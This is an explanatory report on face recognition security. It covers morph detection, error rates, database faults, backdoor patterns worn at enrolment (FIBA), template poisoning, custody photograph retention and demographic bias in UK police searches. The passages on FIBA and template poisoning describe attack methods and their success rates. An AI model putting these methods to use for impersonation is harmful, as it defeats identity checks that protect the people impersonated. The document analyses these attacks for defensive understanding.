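A differential detector also uses a second photograph that the agency trusts, such as one a border gate has just taken. It usually uses face recognition features to look for a mismatch in identity between the two. In the idealised model, a genuine passport photograph might score 0.7 against the live face and a morph 0.5. Retouching can remove a smudge beside the nose but not the accomplice's features, because without them the morph would no longer match both people.

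Demorphing tries to recover the hidden person. If the morph's embedding is m = (a + b)/2 and the live traveller's is a, then

$$2m - a = b$$

gives the accomplice. With a genuine photograph, m is equal to a, and the same subtraction returns the traveller. Real demorphing software reconstructs a picture, which is harder, but a recognisable second face would tell an investigator much more than a suspicion score would. NIST has added a demorphing track to its test. Other researchers use the short videos that some gates record, so that software can give less weight to blurred frames. A 2026 competition for such detectors drew 24 valid entries.

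### Detection rates

ISO/IEC 20059 gives the two kinds of error their names. The morphing attack classification error rate (MACER) and the bona fide sample classification error rate (BSCER), as *Face Re-morphing* (2026) sets them out, are

$$\text{MACER} = \frac{\text{morphs classified as genuine}}{\text{all morphs}} \qquad \text{BSCER} = \frac{\text{genuine images classified as morphs}}{\text{all genuine images}}$$

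The MACER and BSCER correspond to the APCER and BPCER in presentation attack detection, and older morph studies use the latter names. *Face Re-morphing* fixes the MACER at 1% and reports the resulting BSCER. NIST's summary table instead fixes the BSCER at 0.003, or 3 false alarms per 1,000 genuine photographs, and ranks detectors by the morphs they miss.

Early morph detectors performed very poorly. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, found that detectors that examined a single image generally missed more than 88% of morphs when they wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photographs. The exception was a University of Bologna detector, which missed only 5% of morphs made with the university's own method.

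Detectors still depend on familiar software. NIST said in August 2025 that the best single-image detectors can catch up to 100% of morphs at a 1% false alarm rate if they have trained on examples from the same morphing program. On morphs from an unfamiliar program, the detection rate can fall well below 40%, which is a MACER above 60%. The best differential detectors caught between 72% and 90% across all the programs, public and secret. In May 2026, Ngan gave an example at the bottom of that range, a leading differential detector that catches roughly 72% of morphs at a 1% false alarm rate. The German company secunet reports that its differential detector caught 94% of manually made, high-quality morphs in NIST's test, but this is a vendor's account of one of its better categories.

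The results don't support a simple ranking of morph types from easy to hard to detect. Paulo and colleagues compared their detector with others on public datasets. The next table gives equal error rates for three of the detectors. All three were tested on morphs from programs whose output they hadn't trained on, except that the morphs in the training collection were also made with OpenCV software. FERET and FRLL are collections of portraits.

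| Portraits and morphing program | Type of morph | SelfMAD++ | SRL-MAD | SPL-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERET, FaceMorpher | Landmark | 0.4% | 16.5% | 20.4% |
| FERET, OpenCV | Landmark | 0.4% | 5.5% | 25.7% |
| FERET, StyleGAN2 | GAN | 1.5% | 1.9% | 25.3% |
| FRLL, FaceMorpher | Landmark | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| FRLL, OpenCV | Landmark | 0.0% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| FRLL, StyleGAN2 | GAN | 1.5% | 13.0% | 14.7% |
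| FRLL, MorDIFF | Diffusion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.8% |

With the same morphing program, SRL-MAD had an error of 16.5% on one collection of portraits and 0.1% on the other, so the portraits can affect the error more than the blending method does. It separated diffusion morphs from genuine photographs without error, although Raja considers those morphs the hardest. SelfMAD++ had an average error of 1.0% over the paper's nine tests, against 4.8% for SRL-MAD, although the paper's summary claims that SRL-MAD consistently outperforms recent detectors. SelfMAD++ learns from simulated traces of morphing instead of finished morphs.

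A small differential test had similar results. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) compares written prompts for an AI model that judges pairs of photographs. The best prompt detected all 40 GAN morphs and all 40 diffusion morphs but missed 23 of 40 landmark morphs, so its overall MACER of 19% is a poor guide to its performance on any one type. Zero misses in 40 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%.

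Most research uses clean digital files, but many passport offices still scan prints. When NIST tested printed and scanned photographs in 2020, most detectors classified nearly all of them as morphs, including genuine ones. The Bologna detector's miss rate rose by 49% (probably percentage points) on morphs it had caught as digital files. *Printed and Scanned* finds that single-image detectors are still fragile in these conditions. Passport chips cause a similar problem at the border because they typically hold a face image of only about 15 kilobytes, and compressing an image that heavily removes fine detail.

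### One hundred morphs in a million applications

Suppose a passport office runs the detector from Ngan's talk on a million applications, of which 100 (an invented figure) contain morphs. The detector catches 72 morphs and misses 28. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 genuine photographs, raising 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,071 people it flags, about 1 in 140 has submitted a morph. If it flagged only 0.3% of genuine photographs (a BSCER of 0.003), it would raise about 3,000 false alarms but miss more morphs.

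The detector could still be worth having. Staff who checked 1% of applications at random would come across one morph on average, while the flagged 1% contains 72. If each check took half an hour, checking the year's alarms would take about 5,000 hours, or the work of roughly three full-time employees. The harder problem is that staff may not recognise a morph when they see one.

The example also requires a trusted second photograph of every applicant. Someone applying for a first passport by post hasn't supplied one. At renewal the office has earlier photographs, but if the last passport already contained a morph of the same two people, the comparison may not reveal the new morph.

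Requiring two detectors to agree would cut the false alarms. If a second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, the pair would catch 52 of the 100 morphs and raise only about 100 false alarms. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because both detectors could misjudge a face that has aged a lot.

Ngan suggested that agencies begin by running detectors in the background and investigating afterwards whether the flagged photographs were morphs. That would delay nobody, and it would produce an estimate of how common morphs are, which is missing now.

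### How well people spot morphs

People recognise familiar faces easily even in poor pictures, but passport officials nearly always work with strangers. Ngan and Grother show a morph of two famous people that most readers would spot as fake at once, and another of two strangers that looks like an ordinary portrait of a third person.

David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde told the 2026 workshop about a study in which untrained people compared 50/50 morphs with the fraudster's face and wrongly accepted slightly more than two in three. Explaining to people what morphs are lowered this rate by only 10%. Whether that means 10 percentage points or a tenth of the original rate, they still accepted more than half of the morphs. Robertson also said that professionals in other studies did no better than the public. He recommends selecting staff who have a natural talent for recognising unfamiliar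 faces and are often called super-recognisers.

The study tested brief instruction, so it can't rule out that longer training works better. The Norwegian ID Centre offers a course on morphs to government staff.

### What to do after an alarm

NIST IR 8584 recommends that agencies choose a threshold according to their risk and the number of alarms they can investigate. A busy border gate can investigate fewer than a passport office. If the matcher wrongly rejects 1% of honest travellers and a morph detector independently flags 1%, the gate stops about 2% of them. The guide suggests loosening the matcher slightly to compensate, though this would admit more ordinary impostors. An agency could also skip morph detection for passports from countries that photograph applicants in person.

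When a single-image detector flags an application, the examiner looks for visible flaws and checks the file's metadata, which may include the name of the editing program or a location that conflicts with the applicant's address. A careful attacker will have edited the metadata, so the absence of these signs doesn't show that the photograph is genuine. For a renewal, the examiner retrieves all the earlier photographs and compares the new one with each, by eye and with a differential detector and a matcher. The guide's last steps are to reject the application, keep the evidence and ask for a new photograph, taken in front of staff if possible. Because there are about 140 alarms for every real morph, it would be better for an agency to present this as a request for a better photograph than as an accusation.

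At a border, the officer sends the traveller to a second inspection. Staff compare scars, moles and the shape of the ears, though surgery, make-up or a recent injury can explain some differences. If the passport also stores fingerprints or iris images, which the issuing country has usually collected in person, staff can check those too. They also take a new, high-quality photograph and compare the passport photograph, the picture from the gate and the new one. The scores below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

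| Traveller | Passport and gate picture | Passport and new picture | Gate and new picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, recent passport | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Using a morph, recent passport | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Genuine, nine-year-old passport | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The middle score reveals a morph if it is much lower than the matcher usually gives to two pictures of one person and the passport is too new for ageing to explain it. The order of the scores doesn't help, because it is the same for all three travellers. The last two rows are identical, so an investigator needs the date of issue to tell them apart. The investigator also needs to know what scores that matcher gives to ordinary travellers under the same conditions.

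### Searching the database at renewal

Many passport offices already search their whole database for duplicates when someone applies. NIST proposed in 2022 (IR 8430) that the same 1:N search could expose morphs. An office that uses it this way may not have to buy a separate detector.

When someone renews a passport with a genuine photograph, the search should return their own earlier pictures first, with very high scores. If the photograph is a morph, the scores should still be high but noticeably lower. If the database contains both people in the morph, either or both may appear near the top. Strong scores for two different people are a warning sign that a 1:1 comparison with the applicant's own record would not reveal.

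When someone applies for a first passport, searching the database with a genuine photograph should return only weak scores, because the applicant isn't in it. Searching with a morph that includes an enrolled person should return that person with a reduced but still high score.

Ngan and Grother consider the results for renewals particularly promising. The method depends heavily on the matcher, and each agency has to work out which scores should raise an alarm. A strong second candidate can also be a twin, a sibling or the same person enrolled twice. If a first-time applicant submits a morph and neither person in it has a record, the search finds nothing unusual.

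### Photographs taken under supervision

The surest defence is to stop applicants from supplying their own photographs. If an official takes the picture and sends it straight to the issuing agency, the applicant cannot blend it with someone else's. Norway and Sweden were already doing this in 2024, and Germany had planned to follow in 2025. However, applicants have to travel to be photographed, sometimes a long way in a large country. Finland and France use certified photographers, who can work closer to applicants' homes but need vetting and a secure connection to the agency.

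An unattended photo booth or phone app offers weaker protection. It has to sign and encrypt the picture so that nobody can replace it, and it has to detect an applicant who holds up a morph on a tablet. A phone app must also withstand injected images. High-resolution digital files would give morph detectors more detail to analyze than prints do, but would not prevent morphing.

Supervised capture protects only new documents. A passport issued with a morphed photograph remains usable until it expires, often ten years after issue. A country that photographs its own citizens in person also still has to admit travellers from countries that accept photographs by post.

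## False and poor records in the enrolled database

A morphed passport photograph is the best-known kind of bad reference, but databases also contain accidental ones. Clerks save photographs under the wrong name, cameras take blurred ones, and good photographs become outdated. The matcher can't detect these problems because it only measures how similar the probe is to the stored photograph.

A traveller who moves at the wrong moment at a border gate can try again, but retrying doesn't help much when the reference is poor. Suppose a gate wrongly rejects 1% of attempts by genuine travellers (the figures are invented). If every attempt had the same independent 1% chance of failing, one traveller in a million would fail three times in a row. Now suppose instead that one traveller in 100 has a reference so poor that 90% of their attempts fail, while everyone else fails 0.1% of the time. The overall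 rate is still about 1%, but about 7,300 travellers in a million (0.01 × 0.9³) would fail three times in a row. The same people are likely to fail again on their next trip, and the average error rate doesn't show that the failures are concentrated among them.

### Wrong names, poor photographs and double entries

| Fault in the record | Later errors |
|---|---|
| One person's photo under another's name | The named person fails to match; the person in the photo passes as them; searches return the wrong name |
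| Blurred, tiny or partly covered face | The right person fails to match, and strangers match more often |
| Old photo | The right person fails to match, more often as the years pass |
| One person under two names | Searches return two identities for one face |

If a clerk swaps the photographs of two employees, each will fail a check against their own record and pass a check against the other's. A search of the gallery for either employee will find the right face with a high score but return the wrong name. Raising the threshold can't fix this, because the comparison was correct. Someone has to check the record against another source, such as fingerprints or documents.

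A blurred reference, like a blurred probe, can cause both false matches and false non-matches. Suppose embeddings have three numbers, of which the first two distinguish people and the third is common to all faces. Sharp pictures of two strangers might give (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), which have a similarity of 0.1. In blurred pictures, the first two numbers shrink and the third grows, giving (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), which have a similarity of 0.9. If the first person's blurred picture is the reference, their own sharp probe scores 0.6, while the stranger's blurred probe scores 0.9.

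Chen and colleagues found a similar effect when they covered the same part of the face in 1,000 pairs of photographs of different people. Covering the eyes and nose made the two people look much more alike to the network, and covering the mouth or cheeks had less effect. The test only indirectly supports the explanation for blurred pictures, because they hid features instead of blurring them.

If one person has two entries, correcting or deleting one leaves the other in use. Duplicate entries can also make a correct match look like a false one, as happened in some of Grother's tests.

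### Duplicate checks at enrolment

Some driving licence agencies, like passport offices, search for duplicates when someone applies. The Washington State Department of Licensing's *Facial recognition* describes a system in which software compares each applicant's template with all the photographs in the database, and trained staff review any possible match.

If the search misses an earlier record, the person ends up with two records. If it returns a different person who looks similar, and staff accept the match, the agency may refuse a genuine applicant or treat the two people as one person with an alias. If it treats them as one person, staff might add the new photograph to the old record. Either person could then match that record, as with a morph, and one of them could end up with the other's driving offences on their record.

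In 2011, Massachusetts revoked the driving licence of John Gass of Needham, and notified him by letter, after its face recognition software flagged him for looking like another of the state's 4.5 million drivers. According to Popular Science's *Anti-Fraud Facial Recognition System Revokes the Wrong Person's License* (2011), he won a hearing and could drive again within a couple of weeks. A press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Developments in Facial Recognition* (2011) says the system had picked out more than 1,000 cases the year before, though that figure doesn't show how many of the drivers were innocent.

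Face recognition has difficulty telling twins apart. Biometric Update's *DMV's facial recognition software fails to differentiate between twin sisters* reports that 15-year-old twins in Georgia, in the United States, could not apply for driving permits because the software treated them as one person. They had brought their paperwork but did not get to take the test.

The checks seem to deter some fraudsters. In Biometric Update's *Massachusetts identity imposters head to New Hampshire to avoid RMV facial recognition*, a New Hampshire police sergeant says that most of the licence impostors his unit had seen that year came from Massachusetts. This one officer's account suggests that some of the fraud had moved across the state border instead of stopping.

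A careful review can catch false matches before they do harm. Slides from the Massachusetts Registry of Motor Vehicles (2021) describe how analysts compare names, birth dates, addresses, identity documents and driving histories as well as faces. A State Police team then reviews the unresolved matches and recommends a criminal case, an administrative case or no action. Analysts also compare each customer's new photograph with that customer's older ones, which can expose a photograph filed under the wrong name.

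### An enrolled pattern that anyone can wear

Someone who is allowed to enrol can also spoil a record on purpose. In 2024 Chen and colleagues described the Facial Identity Backdoor Attack (FIBA), in which an insider, such as a student or employee, enrols while wearing a computed pattern around the eyes. Anyone who wears the same pattern can then match the insider's record.

Let v be the insider's photograph, x₁ to x_N photographs of other people, and ⊕ p the addition of the pattern p to a face. With f for the embedding and S for cosine similarity, the main aim is to choose the pattern that maximises the average similarity

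$$\max_p\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S\big(f(x_i \oplus p),\, f(v \oplus p)\big)$$

The pattern appears in both of the images being compared. It hides the features that distinguish the wearers and gives them all the same new ones, much as blur did in the three-number example. If only the attacker wears a pattern, it has to make their face resemble the insider's bare face, which is harder.

The researchers tested six networks with a threshold of 0.35, using patterns for five insiders and 500 photographs of other people. They computed the patterns on one network, MobileFace, where every wearer matched. With patterns made from good-quality portraits, between 92% and almost 100% of wearers also matched on the other five networks, whose details the researchers didn't use in the attack. Patterns made from three poorer collections gave lower rates on those five, down to 52%. Without a pattern, no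 more than about 1.5% of people matched. When only the attacker wore a pattern, the rates on the same five networks ranged from 0.2% to 85%.

The next table gives the results for five commercial services. In the tests with worn patterns, five volunteers tried to pass as each of five insiders.

| Service | Pattern added to image files | Worn pattern, insider enrolled from an edited file | Worn pattern, insider photographed wearing it |
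|---|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 100% | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Face++ | 100% | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Alibaba | 99.6% | 15 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| Tencent | 42.7% | 6 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Huawei | 18.6% | 4 of 25 | 2 of 25 |

Huawei's service resisted the attack partly because of its threshold of 0.93. The average score in the file test was 0.90, just below that threshold, so the pattern did make strangers look very similar to the insider. The 25 attempts involved only ten people, so one unusual face could change several results.

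Three access-control devices, all with liveness checks, accepted the volunteers in 13, 25 and 5 of 25 cases. (The paper prints the first rate as 42%, but 13 of 25 is 52%.) When the volunteers also wore ordinary face masks, which hid most of what still distinguished them, all three devices accepted them every time. The device results include no comparison with people wearing masks and a plain patch, so it's unclear how much the computed pattern contributed.

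FIBA needs an insider, but that person needs little authority. Some organisations let people upload a new photograph through an app, and users in the researchers' survey said that staff rarely supervised them when they enrolled. The insider takes a risk because the system logs every visit by an attacker under the insider's name. Staff taking the enrolment photograph would also have a good chance of noticing a printed pattern around someone's eyes.

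The researchers tried a form of adversarial training as a defence. They computed a change that made many faces look alike to a network, then trained the network to tell the changed faces apart. The similarity between people wearing the pattern fell at first. Then the network became worse at recognising ordinary faces, and the similarity rose again, because resisting the pattern depends on being able to tell people apart. The researchers also recommend checking image quality, liveness and patches at enrolment, and asking for a PIN as well as a face, but they didn't measure how well any of this works.

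Earlier papers had already proposed attacks through enrolment. *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) describes registering a face under controlled light, and *Universal Adversarial Spoofing Attacks against Face Recognition* (2021) describes registering a photograph with faint noise that makes it match many people. In *UniID*, also from 2024, the insider wears a pattern only at enrolment, and several chosen attackers can then pass without any disguise, which makes them harder to notice when they are checked. However, the pattern has to suit those particular attackers, and Chen and colleagues report that the success rate drops almost to zero with ten attackers.

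### How an updated template drifts

A good reference can become a bad one if the system updates it. Faces change with age, beards and glasses, so some systems add accepted probes to the stored template. Apple's *FaceID Security Guide* describes two kinds of update. After a successful match, the phone may use the new data for a limited number of further unlocks. After a near miss, if the user immediately enters the passcode, the phone takes another picture and adds its data to the enrolled template. A relative who looks like the owner and knows the passcode could therefore add their own face to the template by accident. In a passage reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Apple says the phone discards data added this way after a finite number of unlocks and if the user stops matching it.

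Some systems keep the new samples side by side, and others blend them into one template. Suppose a blending system gives each accepted probe a weight w, so that the new template is (1 − w) times the old one plus w times the probe. If v is the owner's original template and the system accepts k probes in a row with the impostor's embedding a, the template becomes

$$r_k = (1-w)^k\,v + \big(1-(1-w)^k\big)\,a$$

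With w = 0.1, each update keeps 90% of the previous template. After seven updates with the impostor's probes, the owner's share is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, and the impostor's is about 52%. If the owner then unlocks the device ten times and each of those probes also updates the template, the impostor's share falls to about 18%.

An impostor can be accepted before their face makes up most of the template. If the owner's and impostor's original embeddings are at right angles, the impostor's similarity to the template is about 0.46 after only four updates, enough to pass a threshold of 0.35. But the similarity starts at zero, so the system would initially reject the impostor's own face. An attacker has to begin with a disguise or a printed picture that looks enough like the owner, and change it gradually.

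### Poisoning a template on purpose

In 2012 Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, calculated how many such pictures an attacker needs. Their system stored the average of n photographs and accepted an update only if the new picture was close enough to that average. Call the largest permitted distance d, and the distance from the owner's template to the attacker's D. Each picture can move the average by at most d/n. If n stays fixed, the attacker needs at least nD/d pictures. If n grows with every update, the steps get smaller and the minimum is roughly

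$$n\left(e^{D/d}-1\right)$$

For n = 10 and D = 2d, that is 20 pictures if n is fixed and 64 if it grows. A fixed n of 10 gives each new picture a weight of 0.1, as in the drift example. Fixing n helps the template keep matching its owner as they age, but it also makes the template easier to poison.

The researchers simulated the attack with photographs of 40 people, using every possible pair of attacker and victim. With n fixed at 10, most attacks replaced the template completely within 10 to 20 pictures. The system accepted the attackers' undisguised faces 10% to 20% of the time after five pictures, and close to half the time for most victims after ten. By then it was also rejecting many of the victims, who might notice and enrol again.

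These numbers don't apply to current systems. The matcher was an old one based on simple statistics, and it rejected several genuine users more than half the time even before the attack. The attackers knew the victim's template and all the thresholds, and the victims never used the system during the attack. In *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack*, Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013) gave the attacker only a similar photograph of the victim, such as one from a social network. The attack still worked on the pair of people they show, but it needed more pictures.

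*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) tested the same idea on three neural networks, with 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims. The attacker knew the network but had only one photograph of the victim. The attack used a series of computer-designed glasses, rather than printed faces, to move the attacker's embedding towards the victim's. The system started with ten photographs of the victim, added every accepted picture and never discarded any. An attack counted as successful once the system accepted more than half of the attacker's photographs without glasses.

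| How the system compares a probe | Success after 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of the stored samples | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| With the closest stored sample | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |

The ranges cover the three networks, and the attempts include those in which the system rejected the glasses. Averaging a bad sample with ten good ones weakens its effect. When the system uses the closest sample, one bad sample can be enough, because the attacker only has to resemble that one. The error rates for victims hardly changed, so they would have had little reason to enrol again, unlike the victims in 2012.

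When the attacker had to compute the glasses on a different network, the success rate after ten attempts fell to 5% to 30%. Even then, the attacker could use the target system to estimate which glasses it would accept. Lovisotto and colleagues also drew the glasses onto existing photographs, so nobody wore a printed pair in front of a camera or passed a liveness check. Their thresholds accepted about 1% to 3% of strangers, which is very loose for a phone. They describe their update rule as similar to Face ID's, but a planted sample might expire on a phone that discards added data.

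They also propose a defence that compares the directions of successive updates. Ordinary changes tend to move the template in varying directions, while a poisoning attack keeps moving it towards the attacker. At a threshold that flagged about 5% to 8% of legitimate updates, the check caught over 99% of attacks by the second planted sample. Glasses caused more false alarms than age, pose or beards, because putting them on also moves the embedding in a consistent direction. The check needs two updates to compare, which may be too late if the system matches against the closest sample. The attack tested also made no attempt to vary its direction to avoid detection.

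Updating references can still improve accuracy. *Let the Gallery Learn Itself* (2026) describes a gallery that raised accuracy by 7 to 27 percentage points on faces turned 15 degrees or more. The gallery keeps at most 30 samples and drops the oldest added ones first. It never deletes the owner's original enrolment template, but an impostor's sample could still stay in the record for a while.

Updating can also spread an error across a search gallery. *DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (2025) describes software that starts with one picture of a person, adds every new picture it recognises as that person, then searches again with the larger set. If it adds a stranger's picture, the stranger's other photographs will match it strongly, and the software may add those too.

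### Custody photographs of people never convicted

Police databases can grow in a similar way without automatic updating. Lancashire Police's *Applying to have your custody images deleted from police systems* explains that police in England and Wales may photograph anyone detained at a police station. They can add these custody photographs to the Police National Database, which police forces search to identify faces from CCTV or social media. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* puts the number of searches at more than 25,000 a month and the number of images at more than 19 million. Each searchable photograph could therefore be compared with around 300,000 probes a year.

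Police also search passport and immigration databases, so someone with no police record can appear as a candidate. If officers wrongly arrest them, their new custody photograph can join the gallery for later searches. That photograph will usually be recent, well lit and taken from the front. The person also resembles whoever was in the original probe image, so a search using another picture of the real offender may well return them again. This sequence follows from how the databases work, but how often it happens is unknown.

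The rules on deletion are weaker for photographs than for other biometric data. The solicitor Iain Gould explains in *Big Brother Can't Watch What He Can't See* (2026) that police must destroy the DNA profile and fingerprints of someone arrested for a minor offence but not convicted, but no such law covers their photograph. In 2012 the High Court ruled against the Metropolitan Police's practice of keeping unconvicted people's photographs on the same terms as those of convicted people. Five years later, according to the Home Office's *Government publishes Custody Image Review*, ministers recommended that unconvicted people be able to request deletion, with a presumption that police would agree.

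In *Police Custody*, a parliamentary answer from April 2026, the policing minister Sarah Jones says that forces may keep custody images only where this is necessary and proportionate, and must review them and delete those they no longer need (Jones, 2026). People can also apply for deletion. But someone who was wrongly arrested may not know that the photograph is still on file, and Big Brother Watch says that deletion isn't automatic when police release a person without charge. The group also says that police have converted 12.5 million of the stored images into face templates and use custody photographs for live watchlists.

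Police practice has lagged behind the rules. Computer Weekly's *UK police continue to hold millions of custody images unlawfully* reports that Tony Eastaugh, as biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, warned that forces still held millions of images of people they had never charged and could use them in face searches. The National Police Chiefs' Council has told forces that keeping custody images carries a significant risk of litigation, according to a letter obtained for Liberty Investigates' *Police are unlawfully storing personal data of suspects after they're cleared*. The government told Parliament in April that it intends to introduce a new legal framework for biometrics and facial recognition.

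## Why false matches multiply in large searches

A search of the UK's Police National Database compares one face with about 19 million custody photographs. Each comparison is a chance for a false match, even with a matcher that almost never confuses two strangers. The false match rate (FMR) describes a single comparison, so a rate low enough for a border gate can be far too high for a search of this size.

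### From one comparison to 19 million

Suppose the person in the probe isn't in the gallery. A comparison with one stranger correctly fails with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another, all N of them fail with probability (1 − FMR)^N. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the probability that at least one of them matches:

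$$\text{FPIR} = 1-(1-\text{FMR})^N$$

The average number of false matches per search is N × FMR. When that number is much smaller than 1, it roughly equals the FPIR, so a gallery ten times as large gives about ten times as many false results. The next table uses an FMR of one in a million.

| Images in the gallery | Average false matches per search | FPIR | FMR needed for an FPIR of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
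| 4,000 | 0.004 | 0.4% | 1 in 400,000 |
| 180,000 | 0.18 | 16% | 1 in 18 million |
| 12 million | 12 | over 99.99% | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 19 million | 19 | over 99.99% | 1 in 1.9 billion |

At an FMR of 1 in a million, a search of 19 million images matches an average of 19 strangers, and the chance of no false match is about 6 in a billion. To reduce the FPIR to 1%, the owner needs an FMR of about 5 in 10 billion, roughly 1,900 times lower.

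### Lookalikes, relatives and repeated photographs

Real comparisons aren't independent, because false matches are concentrated among certain faces. Suppose the average FMR is 1 in 10 million. The formula gives 1.9 false matches per search of 19 million images and an FPIR of 85%. Now suppose one probe in ten has an FMR of 1 in a million and the others never match a stranger. The average is still 1.9 false matches per search, but only 10% of searches return strangers, about 19 each. The formula then overstates how many searches go wrong and doesn't show that the same people's searches go wrong every time.

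Relatives are harder to exclude than strangers. Grother and colleagues added photographs of one twin from each pair to a gallery of 640,000 mugshots and searched it with photographs of both. When compared with their enrolled twin, the twins who weren't enrolled often scored above a strict threshold that let only 1 in 1,000 searches return a wrong person. Most twins of different sexes scored below it.

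Twins could cause many false matches at this scale. NIST ran 331,201 searches for people who weren't in its gallery of 12 million. Suppose that 2% of those people have a twin and that 5% of the twins are in the gallery (both figures are invented). About 331 searches would then be for someone whose twin is in the gallery, and if all of them match, twins alone produce an FPIR of 1 in 1,000. Setting the threshold high enough to exclude them would also exclude many people whose own photograph is old or poor.

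If police have photographed a lookalike five times, the formula counts five separate chances of a false match, but the five pictures will tend to match or fail together. The search may return the same wrong person five times, which lengthens the candidate list without adding another suspect. Extra pictures also make it more likely that one has the same angle and lighting as the probe.

Some algorithms adjust their scores for gallery size, so the owner doesn't have to raise the threshold as the gallery grows. Others don't compare the probe with every record. For both kinds, an FMR measured on single pairs poorly predicts what a search will return.

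### Searches of 12 million mugshots

Grother and colleagues' 2021 tests show how strict a large search has to be. At an FPIR of 1 in 400, the 331,201 searches produced about 828 false results from nearly 4 trillion comparisons, an FMR of about 1 in 5 billion. Down to that FPIR, the two best algorithms could reduce false results without missing many more enrolled people. Below it, their miss rates rose quickly because the lowest scores of genuine pairs overlapped with the highest scores of twins, lookalikes and people enrolled under two names.

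Enlarging the gallery increased misses, in which a search fails to find an enrolled person, less than it increased false matches. NIST enrolled the earliest photograph of each of 3.1 million adults and searched with 10.3 million later ones, taken up to 18 years afterwards. Ageing increased the miss rate considerably more than enlarging the gallery to 12 million people did. The more accurate algorithms made fewer errors after 18 years than moderately accurate ones made after four.

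All of these searches used mugshots, most of them sharp and taken from the front with an attendant present. NIST also searched a gallery of visa-style portraits using pictures from self-service kiosks for registered travellers. In those searches, even the more accurate algorithms often missed more than 20% of people. Some of the kiosk pictures cut off part of the face, and others showed people looking down.

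The algorithms have changed since then. In its own announcement, the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) claims first place in NIST's latest mugshot searches, including those of a gallery of 12 million people, and in searches of visa photographs with border pictures. A buyer can't learn from a first-place ranking how many errors the algorithm makes at the threshold the buyer would use.

### Lists without a threshold

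A search without a threshold has an FPIR of 100% because it always returns the highest-scoring candidate, even if every score is low.

A larger gallery also makes the best-matching stranger look more convincing. In an idealised model where strangers' embeddings point in random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match among 4,000 strangers typically has a similarity of about 0.15 to the probe, and the best among 19 million has about 0.24. Embeddings of real faces cluster more, so real top scores are higher, but they also rise with gallery size because more strangers give more chances of a close match.

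A low score on the list doesn't rule anyone out either. Grother and colleagues warn that algorithms aren't designed to show that two pictures are of different people, because a poor picture of the right person can also score low. NIST therefore treats this kind of search as a source of leads that a person must always review.

### The test of the Police National Database

In December 2025 the Home Office published a test of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, the algorithm that police use to search the national database. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a UK measurement institute, carried out the test and describes it in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were police cadets or came from agencies for actors and extras. The probes included custody-style portraits, selfies, and pictures taken indoors and outdoors with a phone or camera.

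The gallery had about 180,000 custody images of about 116,000 people, with roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. NPL ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's portrait in the gallery and 3,914 without it.

Without a threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. It ranked the right person second in two others and couldn't process the last picture. The next table shows the results when NPL applied a threshold. The first row gives the false negative identification rate (FNIR), and the others give the FPIR.

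| | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled people missed, all volunteers | 8.1% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Wrong person returned, all volunteers | 0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
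| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

The probe images were much higher in quality than many used in real searches. The volunteers' eyes were about 200 pixels apart, their faces were in focus, and none of the pictures came from CCTV. The near-perfect ranking may therefore not hold for a blurred still from a shop camera.

The test gallery was also about a hundredth the size of the real one. If comparisons were independent, an FPIR of 0.2% with 180,000 images would become about 19% with 19 million, and 2.7% would become 94%. These are probably overestimates, because false matches are concentrated among certain people. The test produced no false results at 0.90, but even if all 3,914 searches had been independent, that would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.08%, which by the same calculation would become about 8% in the full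 database.

### Differences between groups

At a threshold of 0.80, the FPIR was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The difference between white volunteers and the other two groups was far too large to be chance, but the difference between Asian and Black volunteers could have been. Among Black volunteers, the rate was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for people over 41.

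Press reports said that the algorithm produced false results almost 100 times as often for Black women as for white women. That is correct for this test at this threshold, but the multiple is imprecise because the standard error for white volunteers equals the rate itself, which implies that all their false results came from one person. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women's rate was only about five times white women's, although the gap between the two rates had grown from about 10 percentage points to 57. The multiple shrinks at low thresholds because no rate can exceed 100%.

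A single threshold produces more false matches in one group than in another when strangers in the first group tend to score higher against each other. Uneven training data is a common explanation, but NPL didn't test the cause. It tested a 2020 version of the software, which Cognitec has since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

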